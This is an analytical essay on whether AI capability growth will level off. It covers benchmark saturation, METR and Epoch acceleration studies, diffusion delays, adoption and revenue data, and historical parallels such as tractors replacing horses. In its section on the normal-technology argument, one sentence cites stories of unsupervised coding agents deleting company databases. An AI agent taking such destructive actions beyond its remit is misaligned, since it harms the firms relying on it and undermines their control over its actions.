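He proposes Lindy's Law as a default for people who don't trust any model of AI progress. Under this rule, a process of unknown cause will probably continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He compares it to walking past a geyser with a sign showing when it last erupted. Another eruption within the hour is likely if the last one was ten minutes ago, but would be an extraordinary coincidence if it was 100,000 years ago.

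Alexander dates the AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote in May 2026. If an observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life, there is a 2/9 chance, or 22%, that more than seven-ninths of it has already passed. In that case, its total length is under nine years and it will last less than two more. By the same reasoning, the chance that it lasts at least another ten years is 7/17, or 41%.

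These figures are easy to compute but depend on some arbitrary choices, including when the trend began, which Lindy's Law can't determine. If it began with AlexNet in 2012, it was 14 years old, and the chance that it lasts less than two more years falls to about 13%. If it began with o1-preview in September 2024, when progress changed pace, that chance rises to about 55%.

The estimate also depends on the probability distribution. Alexander assumes a Pareto distribution, in which very long durations are fairly common, and says he doesn't know what this means for AI. The version that gives a 22% chance of less than two more years has a median of seven more years and an infinite average. A Pareto distribution with an average of seven more years gives a 40% chance instead.

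People also probably don't observe a trend at a random moment in its life. They start asking when it will end once it has become impressive, which may be late. And the rule only estimates when the trend will change, which could mean an acceleration as well as a plateau.

Alexander uses the estimate mainly to argue that anyone confident that AI will level off soon should have a model of what will stop it. That argument is sound even if the 22% figure is wrong, and it applies equally to anyone certain that the trend will continue for a decade.

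### S-curves stacked on one another

A technology's progress can stay close to exponential for a long time even when every part of it is levelling off. A forecaster who studied only propeller aircraft could have worked out their top speed correctly and still been wrong about the airspeed record, because jets came next.

Suppose each generation of a technology adds one order of magnitude along its own S-curve, measured in logarithms, and each reaches its midpoint one transition width after the last. The overall growth rate then stays within about 20% of its average. On a logarithmic chart with noisy data, this would look like a straight line.

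If no successor comes, growth slows quickly. Half a transition width after the last midpoint, the growth rate falls to about 40% of its earlier average, and after a full width it is about 5%. The earlier data would not show whether a generation would have a successor. But an engineer could have estimated the limit of the last engines, and an economist could have guessed that no country would pay for anything faster. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives this as an example of knowledge that does better than curve fitting.

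*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from 2026, makes a forecast of this kind for AI. It estimates that time horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gives is that companies had been moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. They can't keep increasing its share so quickly once that share is large. Researchers could check this explanation against what the companies spend, which they can't do with a curve fitted to past scores.

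### Tests that stop at 100%

Many charts of AI progress flatten for the simpler reason that the score can't exceed 100%. *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, by the blogger splained, examines four such charts that the management professor Ethan Mollick had presented as evidence of exponential improvement. On one of them, an exponential curve that doubled every 237 days would have passed 100% in April 2026. The blogger is right that an exponential is the wrong curve for a percentage score.

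The essay then concludes that AI itself is improving along a logistic curve, but this doesn't follow. Scores on a fixed set of questions level off for the same reason a chess program's win rate does, even if the system keeps improving at the same pace.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a recent case. When Epoch released the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are only roughly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems in between and reduced their number from 50 to 43.

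In terms of odds, the chance of solving a problem rose from 1:19 to about 41:1, or roughly 770-fold in 14 months. If the odds rose by the same factor over the next 14 months, the score would go from 97.6% to 99.997%. That would add only about two percentage points, compared with 93 in the first 14 months. A test of 43 problems could not measure such a small gain, because each problem is worth more than two points.

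At that pace, a system goes from 10% to 90% on such a test in about nine months. An AI trend that climbs for ten years could therefore produce S-curves on a dozen successive benchmarks, each of which would appear to show progress ending. To follow the longer trend, researchers have to keep adding harder tests or find a measure without an upper limit.

### Tests for acceleration

Epoch's Capabilities Index is an attempt at such a measure. It combines many benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale, so a system can keep raising its score after reaching the top of the easier tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) used four measures to test whether progress had sped up: the Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics index, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

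The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and predicted the following six months. They then repeated the process, adding one more result each time. This is a stricter test than the one in the Pennsylvania paper, because it scores each curve on data that was not used to fit it.

Epoch found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions for those three. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

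This result is hard to reconcile with a single logistic curve, because the trend in METR's time horizons became steeper and a logistic curve can only become less steep on a logarithmic chart. Stacked S-curves remain possible, with reasoning as a newer, faster curve on top of an older one.

None of Epoch's eight candidates was an S-curve. Five can only accelerate and one is a straight line, so only the two made of separate line segments could have shown a slowdown. The study is therefore better evidence that progress sped up after 2024 than that it had not begun to slow by April 2026. The WeirdML index showed no acceleration, possibly because its tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not emphasised. The three measures that did show acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where training can reward answers that a computer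 has checked.

From August to October 2026, METR looked for signs of acceleration in Anthropic's internal data, including results for models that were not yet public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

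A company's released models may not show where on the curve AI is now. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that the public models alone also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. He thinks the internal models rule out that explanation.

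Outsiders can't check that finding, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to Infobae, METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow and that its index may overstate real improvement. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but said it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and was not confident. If the finding is right, Anthropic was still on the steepening part of its curve in late 2026, but that doesn't show how far away the ceiling is.

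### What the time horizon can and can't measure

The most thorough check of METR's statistics is Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026), which reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a person. The two statisticians instead estimated the relationship from the data.

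They found that the assumption holds fairly well, except for tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Within that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth. The trend would be in doubt if systems had passed through the easy range without improving much, but they also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates almost coincide with METR's published horizons. Their correction mainly affects systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the time of GPT-4, and barely changes the estimates for recent systems.

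The harder problem is measuring time horizons at the top of the range. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR used until May 2026. When a system can do nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on its few failures. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, described a similar problem at an earlier stage of the chart. Only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. The post also said that many of those tasks were in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas in which AI companies were already training their models.

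Choices in the analysis also matter more as the tasks run out. A METR research note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), describes a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. Moving to the larger set of tasks also changed the trend, cutting METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. That raises the implied growth in horizons from about tenfold a year to about seventeenfold.

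METR also publishes horizons at an 80% success rate, which follow a similar trend. They provide less confirmation than they seem to because, as METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (2026) explains, both figures for each model come from the same curve, defined by two numbers, so they aren't fully independent.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to make, and METR has to find people who can complete them. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks in its data and used an expert's estimate instead. They think it would be difficult to extend the method beyond the current maximum of about 30 hours. If longer tasks were added, their difficulty might rise faster or more slowly with length than it does for the current tasks. The new tasks could then cause a bend in the chart even if AI was improving as steadily as before.

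METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI ability for METR's staff to assess, and none of the tests were useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

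Most of METR's earlier tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelancer, who would need longer than someone who already knew the project. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of economically valuable work. It has found similar exponential trends in some other fields, but with horizons of different lengths.

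In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that ordinary work shows a different trend, citing data that OpenAI published about real research tasks inside the company. The tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time were far shorter than METR's trend would suggest, and their length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026. Four months of data from one company can't show whether this slower growth will continue. But if both sets of data are right, AI is on different curves for different kinds of work, and is further along in work that a computer can check than in the messier work that makes up most jobs.

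## From AI capability to change in the economy

AI changes the economy only when people use it, so the curve of its economic effects can be much wider or narrower than the curve of its capability. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use, stretches the curve because some firms take far longer than others to adopt it. Thresholds compress the curve because a system that can almost do a job may have little effect, while a slightly better one may replace most of the people who do it. The same ten-year climb in capability could change an industry over twenty years or in less than two.

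### How diffusion stretches the curve

The best-known argument for slow diffusion is *AI as Normal Technology* by Narayanan and Kapoor (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because invention, use and adaptation each happen at their own pace. *Lab vs. Life*, an outside analysis of their essay, divides the process into four steps, each dependent on the ones before it: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms adopt the products, and organisations change their procedures, structures and rules to make good use of them.

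Products take time partly because an ability that works most of the time may not be reliable enough to sell. In their newsletter of the same name as the essay, Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a food delivery app that works only 80% of the time. They thought companies might need a decade or more to build products that took full advantage of the AI available at the time. The last step can take even longer. American air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious.

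Suppose that, on average, a new ability takes two years to reach a product, and firms then take five years to adopt the product and eight more to reorganise around it. If the whole process took exactly 15 years for every firm, a ten-year S-curve in capability would produce a ten-year S-curve in economic effects 15 years later, so the delay would not make the change more gradual.

The economic effects arrive more gradually than the gains in capability because the delays vary between firms. If the three delays have standard deviations of one, four and six years, and a firm that is slow at one step is no more likely to be slow at the others, the effects take about 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of their total. The steepest year adds about 5% of the total change, compared with 11% for capability. These delays are only illustrative, but they show why a forecaster can't judge how abrupt a change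 will be from the average delay alone.

### How thresholds compress it

A threshold can be a price. Suppose a person charges $40 for a task, and AI's price for equally good work starts at $640 and halves every year. Firms have a financial reason to switch to AI only after four years, when AI's price drops below $40, and they all get that reason at the same time.

An AI system may also need to reach a certain level of reliability before a firm can use it. A system that gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time completes the task correctly only 12% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 82% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 98% of the time. Each improvement cuts the error rate per step tenfold, but a firm that needs the task done correctly at least 95% of the time can use the system only after the second.

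On the S-curve where capability rises a millionfold, the ten-year climb from 10% to 90% can affect an occupation over a much shorter period. Suppose AI can replace people in the occupation's easiest jobs at about 300 times its starting capability, and in the hardest at about 3,000 times. In the first 4.2 years of the climb, capability rises about 80-fold, but AI replaces no one in the occupation. Capability then passes the threshold for every job there within about 18 months. It rises another 80-fold in the remaining 4.2 years, with no further effect on those jobs.

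The change is sudden here because the thresholds are close together. An economy has thousands of occupations, and if their thresholds were far apart, each occupation could change abruptly while total output rose smoothly. An AI system that passed most of the thresholds at about the same time would be much more disruptive.

Passing a threshold gives a firm a reason to switch, but the firm still has to make the change. If the 18-month surge in this example faced the same delays as before, its effects would take about 18 years to go from 10% to 90%. Thresholds therefore make economic change sudden only where diffusion is also quick.

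### The case for a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies and expect AI to have similarly large effects. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, they explain that they predict slow change even if capability keeps rising quickly. They thought it strange that people became more sympathetic to their view after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5, since the view never depended on AI progress stalling and a breakthrough the next day shouldn't have counted against it.

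Narayanan and Kapoor's position is much stronger than a prediction that the curve will soon bend, because it is about what happens after an AI system exists. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted the bend too early, but those failures don't count against this argument. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, how quickly organisations can change will matter much more over the next few decades than where AI capability levels off.

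They also argue that AI is entering an economy in which earlier technology has already sped up the easy parts of most work. The parts that remain slow are often held back by regulation or other outside constraints that better AI doesn't remove. In law and scientific research, competition may absorb much of the gain. If both sides in a lawsuit can write twice as many documents, each has more to read without being any closer to winning.

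Software development is a hard test for this view, because AI is most capable there and few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the work as a sandwich: engineers decide what to build, write the software, and check it and take responsibility for it. AI has greatly compressed the middle layer. The outer layers remain because someone has to understand what users and the business need, and because customers and courts hold people accountable when software fails. Once AI can make a decision, every competitor can use it to do so, and companies gain an advantage only from the harder decisions that still need people.

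Narayanan and Kapoor looked at reports of software companies replacing engineers with AI and found another explanation in every case they examined. Snap, for example, cited AI when it laid off about 1,000 people, but an activist investor had been demanding cuts and the company had lost money every full year since it went public in 2017. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only one company had said yes, covering 46 of about 25,000 workers.

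Those filings are weaker evidence than they appear. Companies answer the question themselves, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI mainly reduces employment by slowing hiring, which doesn't appear in layoff notices. They cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The study couldn't count people who had become self-employed. A gap of that size could be missed in any one year, but if it lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than otherwise.

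Expectations can also move faster than the technology. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had done so because of AI they had put to use. Some firms may then have to rehire. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims about AI, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that some large employers were hiring again because of AI's costs and limitations. He treats this as evidence against the executives who say that a singularity has begun. The rehiring shows that some executives overestimated current systems, but it is weak evidence about later ones.

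The weakest part of the normal-technology argument is that it mixes prediction with advice. Narayanan and Kapoor write that societies can choose to keep people accountable for AI's work through law, policy and shared norms, even after the technical obstacles disappear. That is true, but it doesn't show that societies will do so when supervision is expensive. They regard stories of unsupervised coding agents deleting company databases as shocking exceptions, but also say that nobody has the data needed to tell whether poorly supervised use is increasing.

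### When the slowest step sets the pace

The bottlenecks that can limit AI research also limit other work wherever tasks complement each other. A restaurant that buys a faster oven but keeps the same number of waiters will soon have food sitting in the kitchen.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a review that found developers spend between 9% and 61% of their time writing code, depending on the study. If AI made coding instantaneous and developers spent the time saved on the rest of their work, output would rise by about 10% at the low end and to about 2.6 times its current level at the high end.

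In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much such bottlenecks matter for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people who might be using AI privately. The tools ranged from software that completes a line as a developer types to agents that work on a task alone.

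Among developers who had adopted every generation of tool, the lines of code they produced rose to about 17 times the earlier number, and commits, which are bundles of related changes to a program, rose by 180%. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and releases, the finished versions packaged for users, rose by only 30%. Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers reported doing in minutes what used to take a whole day.

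The economists estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which means that neither is a good replacement for the other. If the two counted equally at the start, doubling AI's output would raise the combined result by about 21%, and even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26%. A larger gain would require more human work or an AI system that can take over some of it.

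People also have to use the finished software. Demirer and his co-authors checked four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had generally risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't increased, and a larger share of them had almost no users. The economists can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or users haven't discovered them yet. Similarly, according to research they cite, language models tripled the number of new books released on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

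The study is limited because developers chose for themselves whether to adopt the tools, although the researchers found no sign that adopters were already following a different trend. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. Results from other studies of the tools conflict. A randomised trial from 2025 found that AI agents made experienced developers 19% slower, while other research found gains of 35% to 40%.

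Narayanan and Kapoor cite the gap between code and releases as evidence for their sandwich explanation. The data fit it, but they don't show that the outer layers will remain hard to automate as AI improves. Demirer and colleagues write that the outcome depends partly on whether future systems produce code that needs less review or take over more of the later stages. An elasticity measured while people still review the work is weak evidence of what would happen if they no longer had to.

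### What the adoption figures measure

People who disagree about whether AI is spreading at record speed or slowly often cite figures that measure different things. The most direct measure of business use is a US Census survey question, on which the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*; Alex Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

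If that share is following a logistic curve towards 100%, its transition width is about 12 years, and it will reach 90% in about nine more years. That width is close to the ten-year climb considered here, but it is sensitive to small changes in the measured rise. A rise of three points would have implied a width of about 16 years, and a rise of five points about nine. The ceiling may also be below 100%. The survey gives all firms equal weight regardless of size, and it counts a firm that uses AI once a week the same as one that has rebuilt its business around it.

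Counts of ChatGPT users rose much faster. The chatbot reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often present as proof that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor object in their 2025 guide that these were mostly curious early users, and that the total was only about 200 million a year later. Growth had slowed from about 50 million new users a month to about eight million. A count of weekly users, the figure OpenAI usually publishes, shows that people keep coming back, but someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who uses ChatGPT all day at work.

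How much people use AI is therefore more informative than how many have tried it. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* slides cite an estimate that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The 2025 guide reports that almost a year after OpenAI added reasoning models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. When GPT-5 began choosing between models automatically, use of reasoning models rose dramatically. This supports the claim that a capability can go unused for a long time, but it also shows that a product change can bring it into use almost immediately.

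Revenue is better evidence that customers find AI useful, because they have to pay for it. *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Unnamed sources put it at nearly $70 billion in September 2026 (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A single source put Anthropic's at more than $65 billion at the end of July (Reuters, 2026, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

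If those reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, or a little over 0.1% of world output. If their revenue tripled every year for four more years, it would reach about a tenth of today's world output. The revenue figures don't show whether that growth will last or how much customers gain. Some customers may be paying for experiments they will abandon, while others may be getting work worth many times the price.

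*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026), a survey of companies, found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting that AI had any effect on their earnings before interest and taxes stayed at 37%. We would expect this if companies adopt AI well before they reorganise.

The McKinsey figure doesn't show that AI's economic effect was flat, though. A firm whose gain grew from 1% of earnings to 10% would be counted in the 37% both times. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs and competition leads them to lower prices, output may rise while profits stay the same. Executives also may not know how much of a change in earnings came from AI.

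According to a May 2026 essay by Kapoor, the journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI has affected the labour market slowly so far. Economic growth was about average, American unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These national figures rule out a large upheaval by early 2026, but not a later one that starts when AI passes a threshold, because the totals would look normal until then.

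### Could AI speed up its own diffusion?

Much of the delay between AI capability and economic change is the time people take to write software that connects AI to a company's records, test it, train staff and redesign procedures. An AI system that could do most jobs could do much of this work, so the delays that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies might shrink as AI improves.

If AI cut all three of the illustrative delays above to a tenth of their length, economic effects would follow capability by about 18 months and take little more than ten years to go from 10% to 90%, compared with about 20 originally. If it eliminated the delays in building and adopting products but reorganisation, the slowest step, took as long as before, the rise from 10% to 90% would still take between 17 and 18 years.

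It is harder to say whether AI could also speed up reorganisation. A new company built around AI has no old procedures to change, so it might take customers from established firms without waiting for them to adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who buy ordinary businesses, such as dental and accounting practices, and try to rebuild them around AI. They think it is too early to tell whether this will work. Law, professional licensing and public trust would still take time to change, since drafting a bill faster with AI doesn't make a legislature pass it sooner.

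Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, arguing that an AI system can't remove limits outside itself by improving its own design. They admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does learn to improve itself. They also expect that if it is wrong, it will be entirely wrong.

Slow diffusion doesn't delay every effect of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker can use a technology to cause harm before organisations have adopted it. They propose strengthening society's defences, but defenders usually work in organisations, with the budgets, rules and procedures that make adoption slow. A ten-year rise in capability could therefore create dangers sooner than it delivers most of its economic benefits.

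### Where the two camps agree

*AI 2027*, published in the same month as *AI as Normal Technology*, is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Scott Alexander and others in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent within a few years. In November 2025 the magazine Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini and some of the people who wrote the two works. They agree on more than the titles of the two works suggest.

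Both camps expect AI to be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well, faster and more cheaply, including learning and adapting to new situations. Before then, when AI automates one task, people will probably move to another, and some other part of the process will limit output. Both camps agree that things would not be normal at all if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Such a system could move to each new task as easily as the people it replaced, leaving few bottlenecks that only people could handle.

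The two camps share many expectations about the near future. They think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet wouldn't be surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. None of them expected strong AGI before 2029, although it was a close call for Kokotajlo, Lifland and their *AI 2027* co-author Thomas Larsen, who gave median dates of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively. Carlini's group spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

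Kokotajlo and his co-authors think a company could build strong AGI largely by automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor instead think developers would have to learn from using AI in the real world, so the time diffusion takes would slow the growth of capability as well as its effects. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. If they are right that capability depends on real-world use, economists can't treat the capability curve as given and then ask how long diffusion takes, because capability would rise along with diffusion.

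### Similar dates, different aftermaths

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, suspects that disagreements about AI risk are still mostly about timing, even among people who expect AGI around the same time. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that many people who aren't worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to transform the world.

Her example is progress in physical technology, such as batteries, materials and robots. She supposes that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year.

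People who expect a fast takeoff think AI would first improve itself for some months, with little visible effect on physical technology. Then, within months or even days, it would produce inventions that would have taken people centuries. People who expect a slower takeoff think AI must also automate the factories and other physical work behind its own production, but that the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, and think automated science might make research modestly faster or might only keep progress from slowing down.

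The pace of technological progress affects many other disagreements. A country with a six-month lead in AI could be 50 years ahead in weapons if technology advances by a hundred years in each calendar year, but only six months ahead if it advances at the old pace. Cotra's measure also distinguishes a ten-year climb in AI's abilities from a ten-year change in the physical world, which people would notice much more.

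Cotra's explanation doesn't cover every disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects, but they also expect strong AGI much later than she does in this example. She adds that people who give the earliest dates for AGI often mean a weaker kind of AI, so the transition that follows appears longer than it would if everyone started counting from the same point.

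## How a ten-year change compares with earlier transitions

Earlier transitions as large as those to farming and industry took far longer than ten years. Farming took thousands of years to become the main source of the world's output, and industry took about two centuries. The changes that happened within ten or fifteen years, such as the disappearance of working horses from American cities, were much narrower.

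For farming and industry, the table gives the time from the technology's first use to the date when it became the largest part of world output in Hanson's model in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). The starting date for farming comes from Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. The dates for steam engines and electric motors come from Jason Crawford's Roots of Progress essay *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024). The figures for tractors and horses come from *Reshaping the Landscape* (2001), by the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, and the smartphone figures come from Pew Research Center surveys of American adults.

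| Transition | Measured from | Measured to | Duration | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | first farms, about 8000 BC | largest part of world output, about 4700 BC | about 3,300 years | time for output to double falls from 230,000 years to 860 |
| Industrial Revolution | first practical steam engine, 1712 | largest part of world output, 1903 | about 190 years | doubling time falls from 860 years to 15 |
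| Electric motors in factories | invention, late 1800s | factories redesigned around them | about 50 years | one motor per machine replaces a central engine |
| Tractors on US farms | 10% of pulling power, about 1920 | 90%, about 1952 | about 32 years | horses and mules fall from 26.7 million (1918) to under 3 million (1960) |
| US horses off farms | 3.45 million, 1910 | 380,000, 1925 | 15 years | 89% fewer horses |
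| US smartphones | 35% of adults, 2011 | 81%, 2019 | 8 years | more than twice as many owners |

Most of these durations would change a lot if we chose a different start or finish. Tractors took about 32 years to go from 10% to 90% of the pulling power on American farms. But the share of farms with a tractor reached 10% in about 1927 and was still only 81% in 1969. Larger farms bought tractors first, and some smaller ones probably hired contractors instead.

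The eight years for smartphones cover only the middle of their rise. A logistic curve through the same two figures has a transition width of about 13 years if ownership levels off at 90% of adults, and 17 if it reaches 100%. By the measure used here for AI, smartphones therefore took more than ten years, even though people could buy one in a shop and use it the same day.

The Industrial Revolution is the hardest transition to put a date on. Hanson's preferred version of his model has industry overtaking the older economy only in 2020. If the next transition were shorter than industry's by the same factor that industry's was shorter than farming's, it would take about 11 years using the 1903 date and about 30 using the 2020 date. Two cases are too few to show which date is right, or whether there is a pattern at all.

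### Crawford's case for decades

Crawford's main example is the steam engine. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical one in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Someone who saw it might have correctly guessed that engines would one day power factories and ships and make horses obsolete. But it took more than fifty years for factories to use engines widely and about a hundred for engines to move ships and trains, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after Newcomen's engine.

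Engineering problems caused much of the delay. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth, which suited a pump but not a mill, so early factory owners did best by using it to pump water back upstream to turn a water wheel. It also burned so much fuel that it was economical only where fuel was cheap, as at a coal mine. Even James Watt's much more efficient engine was too heavy for a locomotive. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, where heavy machinery damaged the soil, so farmers had to wait for the internal combustion engine.

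The main obstacle to using electric motors well was the design of the factory. Replacing one big steam engine with one big motor wasn't enough to get most of the benefit. Owners had to give each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines to follow the flow of work instead of lining them up along a central shaft.

In October 2024, Crawford thought AI was at a similar stage, useful for some work but not yet reliable enough for the rest. He wrote that it had little memory and hardly any ability to plan or check facts. By early 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks that take a skilled person half a day. That is much faster improvement than the history of the steam engine would suggest, and it weakens the engineering part of his argument. Companies still have to redesign their work around AI, as factory owners did around the motor.

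A reader of the essay replied that news of an invention now spreads in hours, and that AI will speed up invention itself. Crawford agreed in the comments on Roots of Progress that both could make this transition faster, but he still expected it to take decades. Another reader asked what would count as the end of the transition.

Crawford measures his historical transitions from the first practical invention until the old technology is obsolete, which is about the longest span anyone could choose. A ten-year S-curve in AI progress could easily fit inside a transition that takes decades by that measure. He also thinks AI could begin a new era comparable to the agricultural and industrial ages, and that sustained economic growth of more than 10% a year "seems not-crazy".

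### Why horses disappeared late

Engines at first increased the demand for horses. Railways carried goods over long distances, but people still needed horses to move them between the station and farms or houses. Crawford quotes an American agricultural census of 1860, taken almost 150 years after Newcomen's engine, on the "extraordinary increase in the number of horses". A forecaster who relied on the number of horses would have concluded that engines were no threat to them.

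In *Horses*, a short 2025 talk, Anthropic researcher Andy Jones uses the same history to argue that steady progress can lead to abrupt replacement. He says engines improved by a steady 20% a decade for two centuries, and horses were unaffected for the first 120 years. Then, he says, 90% of America's horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950. He compares this with his own job, where within six months Anthropic's Claude took over 80% of the questions that new staff used to ask him and his colleagues.

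Olmstead and Rhode's figures don't support his dates. The pulling power of farm animals fell by only about half between 1930 and 1950, and by 86% over the forty years from 1920 to 1960. The number of horses off the farm fits his account better. It fell from an estimated 3.45 million in 1910 to 2.13 million in 1920, and then by another 82% in five years.

Farm horses lasted longer partly because early tractors could do only some of their work. These tractors could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops, so farmers who bought one still needed horses. In 1940, four-fifths of farms with a tractor also kept horses or mules. The first tractor that could work among row crops, the Farmall, went on sale in 1924. Tractors of this general-purpose type rose from 38% of tractor sales in 1935 to 85% in 1940.

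Individual improvements could spread very quickly. One manufacturer introduced rubber tyres on its tractors in 1932, and six years later 95% of new American tractors had them. But in 1945 about 28% of the wheeled tractors on farms still didn't, because farmers kept their old machines. Similarly, a farmer with a healthy horse had a reason to keep using it even if he would never buy another. Olmstead and Rhode therefore treat the shift from horses to tractors as a problem of when to replace equipment that still works, and they conclude that it happened much faster than historians had thought.

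National averages also hide faster local changes. In Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi, tractors' share of pulling power rose from 31% to 72% during the 1940s, a gain of 41 percentage points. The national share never rose by more than 29 points in a decade.

AI could spread faster than tractors, because a company can replace an old model with a new one without waiting for anything to wear out. But like a farmer with an early tractor, a company whose AI system can do only part of a job has to keep paying for the old way of working too, until a system can do the rest.

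### Hanson's growth modes

Crawford accepts that each great transition was faster than the one before. Hanson modeled this pattern by treating economic history as a sequence of "modes" (hunting, farming and industry), each with its own exponential growth rate for world output. A new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the economy and has little effect on total growth until it becomes large.

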